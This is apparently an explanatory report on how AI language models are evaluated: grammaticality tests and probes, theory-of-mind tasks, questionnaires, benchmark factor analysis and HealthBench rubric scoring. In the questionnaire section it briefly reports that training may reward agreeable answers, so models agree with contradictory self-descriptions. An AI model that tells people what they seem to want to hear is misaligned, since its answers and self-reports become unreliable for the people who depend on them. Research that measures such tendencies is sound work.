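A mathematical argument explains why pairs can work when a cut-off fails. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, assume that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, P(m), and on whether the speaker makes a grammatical error. Let ε be the small chance of an error and K the number of different errors the speaker could make. The correct sentence then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing the first by the second gives

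P(correct) / P(incorrect) ≈ K/ε.

The message has cancelled out, which is why the two sentences in a pair should mean nearly the same thing.

Suppose ε is 1% and K is 10, so that a correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its faulty partner. If a common message has a probability of one in a million, its faulty version has a probability of one in a billion. A rare message with a probability of one in ten billion is less probable than that faulty version, even when expressed correctly. No probability cut-off can separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones here, although the correct sentence in each pair is the more probable. Similarly, GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Using 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues confirmed that the probabilities of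 unpaired good and bad sentences overlap heavily.

The failed cut-off is therefore weak evidence that the models lack grammar. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it, and a probability comparison cannot show whether a model can do the same. It measures whether the model has learned to prefer one form to another. Asking a model directly also tests whether it can state a judgment, and that ability matters more to someone who wants a proofreader.

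The abilities to use grammar and to judge it can develop separately. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) notes that models trained only to predict text seem unable to say explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, although their probabilities reflect grammar. They gain this ability after brief further training on ordinary instructions, even when these contain no grammaticality judgements. Lupyan, who co-wrote the 2024 reply to Dentella and colleagues, compares such models to children, who speak well before they can judge sentences.

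According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), language models, especially smaller ones, were still weak at giving explicit verdicts on sentences in 2025. The models typically paraphrased or translated a sentence before judging it, which often obscured the feature they were supposed to judge. Evaluators of commercial systems may nevertheless have to rely on such verdicts, because many companies do not release their models' probabilities.

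### Probes of a model's internal activations

Researchers with full access to a model can also examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They record the activations for many words or sentences that linguists have labelled, for example by marking nouns and verbs. They then train a small program, called a probing classifier, to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new examples. If it succeeds, the activations contain enough information to recover the linguists' categories.

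A powerful classifier may succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. These give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a classifier can do well only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a classifier's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity. Suppose one classifier identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 93% on the control task, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler classifier has a selectivity of 26 points, compared with 4 for the other, and gives better evidence about the model because it has less capacity to memorise.

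In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) chose a probe, or classifier, with almost no capacity to memorise. They averaged the activations of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and used the difference as a direction, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. Once the activations are centred around zero, the probe classifies a new sentence with activations x as grammatical if θᵀx is above zero. Li and Kim usually fitted the probe to 1,600 sentences, repeated this 100 times with different samples, and compared the results with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version by a statistically significant margin of at least five points.

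Shuffling labels is a different safeguard from a control task, because shuffled labels follow no pattern and even a powerful classifier could not predict them for new sentences. Comparing probes against ones with shuffled labels guards against lucky results, while using a simple probe guards against memorisation. Li and Kim also tested activations from just before the error, such as those for "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". The sentence is still correct at that point, and the probes did about as well as those with shuffled labels.

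Li and Kim studied 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), including the recent Qwen3 family. They found a direction for grammaticality across a wide range of these models. Probes fitted to one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others, and to some degree in other languages. Plausibility and other properties of the sentences could not fully explain the results. This transfer between phenomena is better evidence of general grammatical knowledge than a high score on one set of pairs, because a shortcut like "agree with the leftmost noun" would help little with phenomena unrelated to agreement. However, it doesn't establish that the models use the information when they write, and the models tested were much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

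A probe's results also depend on how linguists labelled its examples. In "The cat will sleep on the sofa", the Universal Dependencies scheme treats "sleep" as the head of the sentence and attaches "will" to it. A variant, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, treats "will" as the head and attaches "sleep" to it. Both analyses are defensible. In 2020 Artur Kulmizev and colleagues probed two older models, BERT and ELMo, for both structures in 13 languages. Overall, the probe recovered Universal Dependencies structures better, though the difference varied with the language and the layer of the model. The difference was also related to the shapes of the sentence diagrams that each scheme produces, so the probe may partly have favoured diagrams that were easier to recover. A team that had used only the surface-syntactic scheme would have reported lower overall scores for the same models.

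Ilia Kuznetsov and Iryna Gurevych found a similar effect with meaning that year. They probed BERT for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. Some schemes give the doer a numbered label, others use a named role such as Agent, and others list properties such as whether the participant acted deliberately. The choice of scheme changed which of BERT's layers seemed to contain this information. Even versions of the same scheme gave detectably different results. A claim that a model processes meaning in its later layers may therefore partly reflect the labels a linguist chose.

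### Linguists against lay speakers

The cognitive scientists Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko criticised linguists' methods in 2010. Papers on syntax often relied on the judgements of the author and a few colleagues about a handful of sentences, with no statistics. The author usually knew which judgement the theory predicted, and this might bias their judgement of borderline sentences. Gibson and Fedorenko argued that linguists should run experiments with more sentences and with participants who did not know the theory.

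Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida tested how much difference this would make. They randomly sampled contrasts from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of grammatical theory, leaving 148 after they removed duplicates. For each contrast, they used eight sentences of the better kind and eight of the worse. In 2013 they reported the judgements of 936 online participants, who rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, or chose the better of two. Lay speakers and linguists agreed on about 95% of the contrasts. Sprouse and Almeida had earlier found at least 98% agreement for examples from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, one of the books BLiMP's makers consulted when choosing its phenomena.

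In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) repeated all three tasks with ChatGPT and reanalysed the human data. They instructed ChatGPT to act as a linguist and ran each item 50 times. The table gives the percentage of the 148 contrasts on which each group significantly preferred the sentences that linguists consider better. The mixed model is usually stricter because it also tests whether the preference would hold for new sentences of the same kind.

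| Task | Lay speakers, one-tailed test (%) | ChatGPT, one-tailed test (%) | Lay speakers, mixed model (%) | ChatGPT, mixed model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference sentence | 92 | 91 | 86 | 73 |
| Rating on a seven-point scale | 93 | 95 | 87 | 75 |
| Choosing the better of two | 94 | 88 | 91 | 89 |

Qiu and colleagues consider the best single measure to be a forced choice between two sentences, analyzed with a mixed model. By this measure, ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 89% of contrasts and lay speakers on 91%. Lay speakers' choices did not confirm 13 contrasts, but they rarely showed a significant preference for the sentence linguists had judged worse. Most of the linguists' apparent errors were thus contrasts too weak for the experiment to confirm.

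In six contrasts, ChatGPT clearly preferred the opposite sentence from people. In one pair, more than 90% of people preferred "Who the hell asked who out?" to "Who asked who the hell out?", while ChatGPT chose the second more than 90% of the time. Its high overall agreement may be partly due to memorization, since the sentences came from a published journal.

This was a February 2023 version of ChatGPT. In the same month, Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave correct verdicts only 57% of the time. The two teams used different sentences, but the difference in task probably explains much of the gap, because a model that tends to say "yes" can still choose well between two sentences.

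The task matters just as much when researchers test linguists' intuitions. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida checked whether speakers preferred one kind of sentence to another, and BLiMP's answer key depends only on such preferences. Dentella and colleagues' key also requires each ungrammatical sentence to be unacceptable when judged alone. Speakers may agree that one position for an adverb is better than another and still accept both. The high replication rates therefore support keys for minimal pairs more strongly than keys for yes-or-no questions.

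They also come from English, where many linguists can challenge a doubtful example. In 2018 Tal Linzen and Yohei Oseki picked out published contrasts in Hebrew and Japanese that seemed doubtful to them, and asked large groups of native speakers to rate the sentences. About half of the contrasts failed to replicate. Because they chose the most suspicious examples, this doesn't mean that half of all judgements in those languages are wrong, but it does show that bad examples can survive publication and that a linguist who speaks the language can often spot them. Makers of minimal-pair tests in Russian, Chinese and other languages can ask such linguists which examples most need checking by lay speakers.

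Training in linguistics may change how people judge sentences. In 2010, Ewa Dąbrowska compared linguists' and lay speakers' judgements of questions in which the question word belongs to a later clause, such as "What do you think she wants?", and found that they diverged. Linguists may expect sentences with the same structure to be equally grammatical, whatever words they contain, or they may be influenced by reading many invented examples that differ from ordinary speech. The first explanation would be a problem for BLiMP, because its templates rely on the same expectation when they give a thousand pairs the same label for sharing a structure. The lay speakers who checked BLiMP saw only five pairs from each thousand.

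### Theory in the choice and reading of tests

Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that linguists have no agreed list of core grammatical phenomena. For BLiMP, they chose phenomena that appear often in syntax textbooks, then kept those they could express in templates with sentences of equal length. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can supply, usually makes a sentence shorter, so BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it. The templates follow mainstream American English, and some of the contrasts do not exist in every dialect. A high score therefore shows command of the parts of grammar that textbook authors emphasise and that fit the format.

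Other researchers choose constructions to settle a particular argument. Generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky, hold that speakers have an abstract grammar that arranges words in a hierarchy, and many think part of it is innate. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on three constructions that this school has long cited as evidence, using 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian. The models rated each sentence from 1 to 5. The expected answer was 5 for a grammatical sentence and 1 for an ungrammatical one, with no intermediate score for marginal cases.

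Johnsen wanted to know whether GPT-4 recognises which auxiliary verb should move to the front of a statement to form a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 scored 100% in English. In one example, the statement is "The boy who is crying will go outside", the grammatical question is "Will the boy who is crying go outside?", and the ungrammatical one is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" But the statement doesn't contain "had", so a model could reject the ungrammatical question without knowing which verb should move. "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" would be a better test, because it moves the wrong verb from the same statement.

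The answer key for another construction is less certain. Johnsen counts "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" as grammatical, on the theory that the first gap permits a second one after "in". Johnsen marks the version ending in "believed in it" as ungrammatical when describing the design, but treats it as generally well formed when discussing the results. The version with "it" probably sounds more natural to many English speakers. A panel of lay speakers could have settled the question before anyone scored a model.

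Tests that ask models to analyse language rely openly on a linguistic theory. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, asked models to draw the structure of ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", where "cast" may be a plaster cast or part of the verb "cast out". The prompt told the models to assume X-bar theory, one of several competing accounts of sentence structure. Beguš and colleagues chose it because it is well established, probably common in training data, and easy to grade. In a February 2025 version of the study, three linguistics graduate students marked each part of 480 answers right or wrong, and the majority decided. OpenAI's o1 far outperformed three older models. The score measures skill with the chosen theory, and Beguš and colleagues say they are not arguing for particular claims in linguistics.

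Linguists also disagree about what a pass or a failure means. Johnsen takes GPT-4's successes as support for the view that a learner can acquire grammatical structure from text alone, without innate rules. Kodner and colleagues, who defend generative linguistics, reply that a model may pass by using a shortcut, and that even a genuine pass would not show that it works as people do. They consider failures more informative, because a failure rules out that particular model as an account of human language. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, two of BLiMP's makers, consider successes more informative, because a success proves that some network can learn the contrast being tested, whereas a failure may only reflect the limits of current technology. Lupyan calls judging models by how well they fit one theory of language "self-serving and unscientific".

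In Johnsen's results for sentences like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", GPT-4 gave the expected ratings for 83% of the English items and 29% of the Norwegian ones. These results could support either side, since Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning gives more weight to the English success, and that of Kodner and colleagues to the Norwegian failure. Linzen and Oseki's findings suggest first checking the expected ratings by asking a group of Norwegian speakers to rate the sentences.

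## How do cognitive scientists adapt psychological tests to AI systems?

Linguists wrote BLiMP's sentence pairs to test language models. Cognitive scientists more often start with a test that psychologists designed for people, so they have to find out whether it measures the same ability in a model. They have argued most about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want.

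The usual test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, someone who understands that she missed the move will say the basket, while someone who ignores her point of view will say the box.

### From one story to a controlled test

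*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used a variant about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes a sentence in which Sam phones a friend about the bag she has found, and the correct completion is "chocolate".

A model could answer correctly without considering Sam's beliefs, for example by repeating the label or by treating the character in this kind of story as always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three control versions in which Sam's belief is true. The table shows how they detect both shortcuts.

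| Version of the story | Right answer | Answer from repeating the label | Answer from assuming Sam is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the "chocolate" label on the closed bag | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Sam looks inside before she reads the label | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |
| The label says "popcorn" | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam what the bag holds, and she believes it | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |

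Kosinski also swapped "popcorn" and "chocolate" in all four versions to detect models that favored one word regardless of the story. A second prompt for each story tested whether the model could identify the bag's actual contents. To solve one task, a model had to complete all 16 prompts correctly. A model choosing randomly between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 tries.

The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Kosinski could also do things that are impossible with children, such as resetting the model to erase its memory of a story, or repeating a prompt 1,000 times to see how stable the answer was. ChatGPT-4 answered correctly more than 99% of the time when the label was correct or the cousin had called, but only 88.5% of the time when Sam had looked inside the bag.

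Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, recommends several such practices from cognitive science: new material, minimal differences between stories, repeated answers, control conditions, and more than one kind of task for the same ability. Kosinski's study still used only false-belief tasks. It also took children's scores from earlier studies, so the children had not answered the same questions as the models.

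### The dispute over theory of mind

Kosinski added the true-belief controls only after critics attacked the original study. The first version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), reported that one early GPT-3 model solved about 40% of the tasks and a later one 70%. GPT-3.5 predicted false beliefs about 90% of the time, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to use language.

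Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details that should have changed the answer. One story involves a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate when it was transparent, 98% when she could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket.

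Ullman's results also depended on small details of the test. When a different prompt about the transparent bag asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an extra space before one of the sentences. The answer to one of the cat stories is also open to dispute. Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him, but the story ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

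*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) offers another explanation for the failures. The models may have been able to track beliefs but lacked common sense about transparent bags. Their performance held up when the altered stories spelled out everyday inferences, such as that someone who looks at a transparent object recognises its contents.

Under Kosinski's revised rules, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Stricter scoring could explain much of the fall from nine in ten to 20%. If a model gets each prompt right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 right only 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶ = 0.185). By the same calculation, ChatGPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% per prompt. Real errors probably cluster in the harder versions, so these figures are rough.

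Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, and recruited 1,907 people over the whole study. They added new items to the published ones and scored the models by the same rules as the people. The models and the people all scored almost perfectly on the false-belief tests. GPT-4 did better than people on irony and hints but much worse on faux pas, which are remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something.

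In one of these stories, Jill has just put up new curtains and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The important question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is no. In nearly all of its errors on such questions, GPT-4 replied that the story did not give enough information. That is literally true, so answering correctly requires assuming the likelier explanation, as people readily do.

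GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, or it might have inferred it without giving a definite answer. Strachan and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by asking GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly.

But "didn't know" was the right answer for every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also get full marks. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, had even outscored people on the original questions. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested the opposite, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers followed the clues, as did the answers of 900 new participants. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ significantly between stories that implied knowledge and stories that gave no clue. The experiment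 supported the explanation that GPT-4's apparent failure was due to caution, and it cast doubt on LLaMA2-70B's apparent success.

Strachan and colleagues also tested alterations like Ullman's on GPT models and 757 people. The models did badly again, but people also failed on half of the altered stories. Without this human comparison group, researchers would not have discovered that such changes can trouble people who have a theory of mind, contrary to what Ullman had assumed.

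### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most studies of theory of mind in models have used false-belief tests and GPT models, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Outsiders cannot inspect GPT models' training data, and a company can withdraw a model before anyone repeats an experiment. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 models that anyone can download. They used 192 versions of 12 stories, varying whether a character sees an object move and which location the story mentions first and last. Earlier, 613 people had each completed the last sentence of one version. The team compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations at the same point.

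Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, and the average was 56.4%. People scored 82.7%, so they too would have missed a pass mark of 100%. Accuracy generally rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

Trott and colleagues also used the models to study people. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people fell within the range found across the models, so people could have learned it from patterns in language. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model, which suggests that language patterns of the kind these models learned do not fully explain how people track beliefs.

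Other recent scores vary widely. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of mental states such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on chains of six, perhaps partly because it has a better memory for long chains.

By contrast, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on stories generated by a program that varies who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites these figures, which come from stories selected to be difficult for models. Like the questions that survived the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, these stories reveal weaknesses but don't measure how often a model fails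 on ordinary ones. All the models named here are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

Tests that require a model to act on its inferences may give different results again. In the game Decrypto, players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language-model agents did worse than both people and simple programs based on word similarity.

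### Crediting a model with too much or too little

Anthropomorphic bias is the tendency to credit a model with human qualities without good evidence. Anthropocentric bias is the tendency to hold a model to human standards without justifying them, and to deny it an ability because it differs from people. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism.

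Auxiliary oversight means assuming that a model lacks an ability because it fails a test, when something else may have caused the failure. GPT-4's caution about faux pas is one example. Another comes from a comparison of people and models on nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man", although other nouns come between them.

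Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult nested sentences. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, to give them context comparable to the people's training. The models then did as well as people or better, and handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people.

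The original study compared prepared people with unprepared models, so its result could have come from the preparation, and Lampinen's re-test suggests that much of it did. Testing both groups without preparation would also have been fair, but it would have measured how well each copes with an unfamiliar task instead. Unequal instructions had also complicated the linguists' dispute over 80 sentences.

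Limits on computation can also hide a model's ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars that were too small. It favoured the wrong noun when researchers allowed it only a few rounds of internal calculation, but the right one when they allowed more. An evaluator who allowed only a few rounds would have recorded a failure on a problem the model could solve.

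Mechanistic chauvinism means denying that a model has an ability merely because it works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a general method that no human uses. They would count it as competent at addition because its method works for new numbers. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would not be competent, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table.

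Brain imaging suggests that people have regions that respond more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence of machinery dedicated to thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues tested whether two open models also treat beliefs as special. They compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with short Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old value after the original changes.

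In one study, researchers ran a model on two matched prompts, copied the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between parts of a text) from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for every head. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads responded when a belief, a photograph or a copied list no longer matched the current situation, and a later group retrieved the answer. Across all heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. A signal taken from the photograph stories could shift the model's answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief stories.

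Someone who defines theory of mind as a mechanism dedicated to reasoning about other minds would conclude that the models had not used it. Millière and Rathkopf would instead ask how widely the mechanism works. The evidence so far is narrow because the stories followed three simple templates, and Sahin and colleagues have not tested whether the same attention heads matter in stories like Sclar's. They also caution that the models may have belief-specific mechanisms that the study did not find.

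### Objections to the charge of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point for assessing models, but not as a requirement. They are answering the objection that it is the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. They reply that if the definition of an ability included its biological basis, no computer could have it, and experiments would be pointless.

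A harder problem is that someone defending a model can blame almost any failure on a demand of the test other than the ability it is meant to measure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched people on analogies between strings of letters, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models' performance dropped when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly. This defence is useful only if someone can test it, for example by giving the model a tool that counts and checking whether its score recovers. Even if the defence is correct, the failure still matters to a user who needs the model to do the whole task.

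Ullman's position is close to the opposite of Millière and Rathkopf's, although it predates their article. Ullman argues that evaluators should start out sceptical, and that they can doubt a machine that passes a test even if the test is valid for people. When people judge another mind, they can reasonably consider how it produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly ask for more controls, like those used in animal research, against simpler explanations such as learned associations.

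Ullman also thinks that revealing failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine solves 100 easy multiplications and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it shouldn't get a score of 99%, because it has probably memorised the easy answers. But many people who understand multiplication would also fail on 213 × 261 without pen and paper. To check whether the machine has the same problem, an evaluator could let it write out its working. If it still fails, Ullman's explanation that it memorised the easy answers becomes more likely.

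### What a questionnaire measures in a model

Psychologists also give models questionnaires about personality, values and emotions. These raise the question of whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a person, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes as the problem of construct equivalence. Evidence about how people respond cannot answer this question.

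One warning sign, which Lin (2027) reports in *From Prompts to Constructs*, is that models can agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Suppose a questionnaire scores agreement from 1 to 5 and reverses the scale for statements about introversion. A person who answers 3 to both statements averages 3. A model that answers 5 to both also averages 3, because its answer about introversion is reversed to 1. The same score may reflect a moderate temperament in the person but only a tendency to agree in the model. Lin calls such results "measurement phantoms", regularities in a model's output that researchers mistake for psychological traits.

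The habit may come from training that rewards agreeable answers. The training data may also include well-known questionnaires, which would let models give consistent answers from memory. Small changes in format can affect answers more than content does. In one study that Lin cites, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

Unstable answers limit what a score can predict. If a measure has a reliability of r, its observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed √r. A reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. A good personality questionnaire for people has a reliability of around 0.8 over eight weeks, which allows correlations of up to about 0.9.

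Even if a language model answered a personality questionnaire consistently, it would be unclear what the questionnaire measures. People's answers to questions about extraversion tend to correlate, and personality questionnaires usually yield five broad groups of traits. Statistical models of this structure fit language models' answers poorly. A language model can also score low on extraversion and then write highly extraverted replies. A chatbot's description of itself is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will behave.

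Under Lin's strict standard, a score measures a trait only if the trait is present and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people involves a lasting self, an experience of time and a body that can come to harm. Lin therefore wants evidence that the process behind a model's answers fits the intended interpretation of the score. This demand can look like the chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf criticise, but how far the two views conflict depends on the construct. A model can count as adding even if its process differs from a person's, because addition is mainly a matter of getting right answers by a general method. Anxious sentences are much weaker evidence of anxiety, because feeling is part of what people mean by the word.

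Researchers can avoid some of these problems by redefining the construct. Ye and colleagues use terms such as "personality" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that it works the same way in models as in people. Some tests designed for models do better than questionnaires borrowed from human psychology. One test inferred values from a model's free writing, and the results largely matched the arrangement of values that a leading theory of human values predicts. Another measured how positively or negatively models responded to 5,000 neutral words, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote.

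### Starting from human abilities or from model scores

Researchers with many models' scores on many tests can look for constructs statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses mathematics tests as an example. If several tests measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity). Those scores should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the tests may measure only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

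The standard statistical model is

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of test scores, f its levels of the underlying abilities, or factors, and e the error. The table L records how strongly each test depends on each factor. Researchers can decide in advance which tests belong to which ability, or let the scores determine the groups.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took the first approach in 2024 with 591 language models. They assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. The scores did not fit this division. They fit acceptably with only two factors, one combining reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor that affected every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

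In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues grouped tasks using the scores of 29 models. They found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, although the statistical fit fell below the usual standard for social science. The process still involved expert judgement. Burnell, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the ability it seemed to require, and the team interpreted the factors after the calculation.

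With both approaches, researchers can mistake a model's size for an ability. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two unrelated skills will rise together in a sample of small and large models, just as shoe size and vocabulary do in a sample of children of different ages. Models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for model size.

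*Quantifying construct validity* proposes a combined model in which an AI system's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores. In the simplest version without size, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the combined model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. The combined model also transformed the scores to allow for a curved relationship between ability and performance. The transformation seems to explain the change, since a version with it but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The combined model predicted results on unseen tasks with less error on average than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

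Starting from a human theory assumes that abilities divide in models roughly as they do in people, but researchers can test the theory against the scores, and Ilić and Gignac's scores contradicted it. Deriving abilities from scores avoids that assumption but depends more on the sample of models and tasks. Companies may release only the models that do well, related models share much of their design and training, and an ability that every model has to the same degree will not appear as a factor. Researchers must also use judgement to name the factors. Burnell and colleagues' "comprehension" factor covered tasks as different as recalling facts and logical deduction, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so another expert might have named it "scale".

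## How do experts' standards become scoring rubrics, and who applies them?

A doctor can reply well to a worried parent in many ways, so evaluators can't score the reply against a single right answer, as they can with a false-belief story. To score open-ended answers, they need experts' standards in a form that someone can apply thousands of times. Two well-known OpenAI tests handle this in opposite ways. For HealthBench, physicians wrote down their standards in advance, and a language model applies them. For GDPval, professionals compare finished pieces of work and decide which is better, without written criteria.

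### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a health professional. The model being tested has to write the next reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and whether a model asks for missing context.

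According to TechRound, each HealthBench criterion describes something a reply should contain or avoid, and carries up to 10 points or a penalty. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria specifically for individual conversations, and 70% described content to include rather than avoid.

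The grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. If criterion j is worth pⱼ points, and mⱼ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

score = Σ mⱼpⱼ / Σ max(pⱼ, 0).

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, including penalties. The denominator is the sum of all the positive points available, so a reply that earns all of them and no penalties scores 1.

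Suppose a rubric for a parent's question about a baby with a fever gives 8 points for advising urgent care, 5 points for asking the baby's age, and −6 points for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A reply that advises urgent care, doesn't ask the baby's age and recommends aspirin earns 8 − 6 = 2 of 13 possible points, or about 15%. Without the aspirin, it would have scored 8/13, or 62%. If a physician had set the penalty at 10 points, the total would have been −2. The choice of weights can change a score as much as the model's answer does.

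Published scores run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0 can conceal heavy penalties. OpenAI reports 0.0% for GPT-4o on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and 31.6% for its later model o3. A reader can't tell from the zero whether GPT-4o earned almost nothing or lost more points than it earned.

The grader is a language model, GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI had physicians grade replies against 34 consensus criteria, which recur across many conversations. OpenAI applied a criterion to a conversation only if most of the physicians consulted agreed that it belonged there. The physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 replies, or about two per reply.

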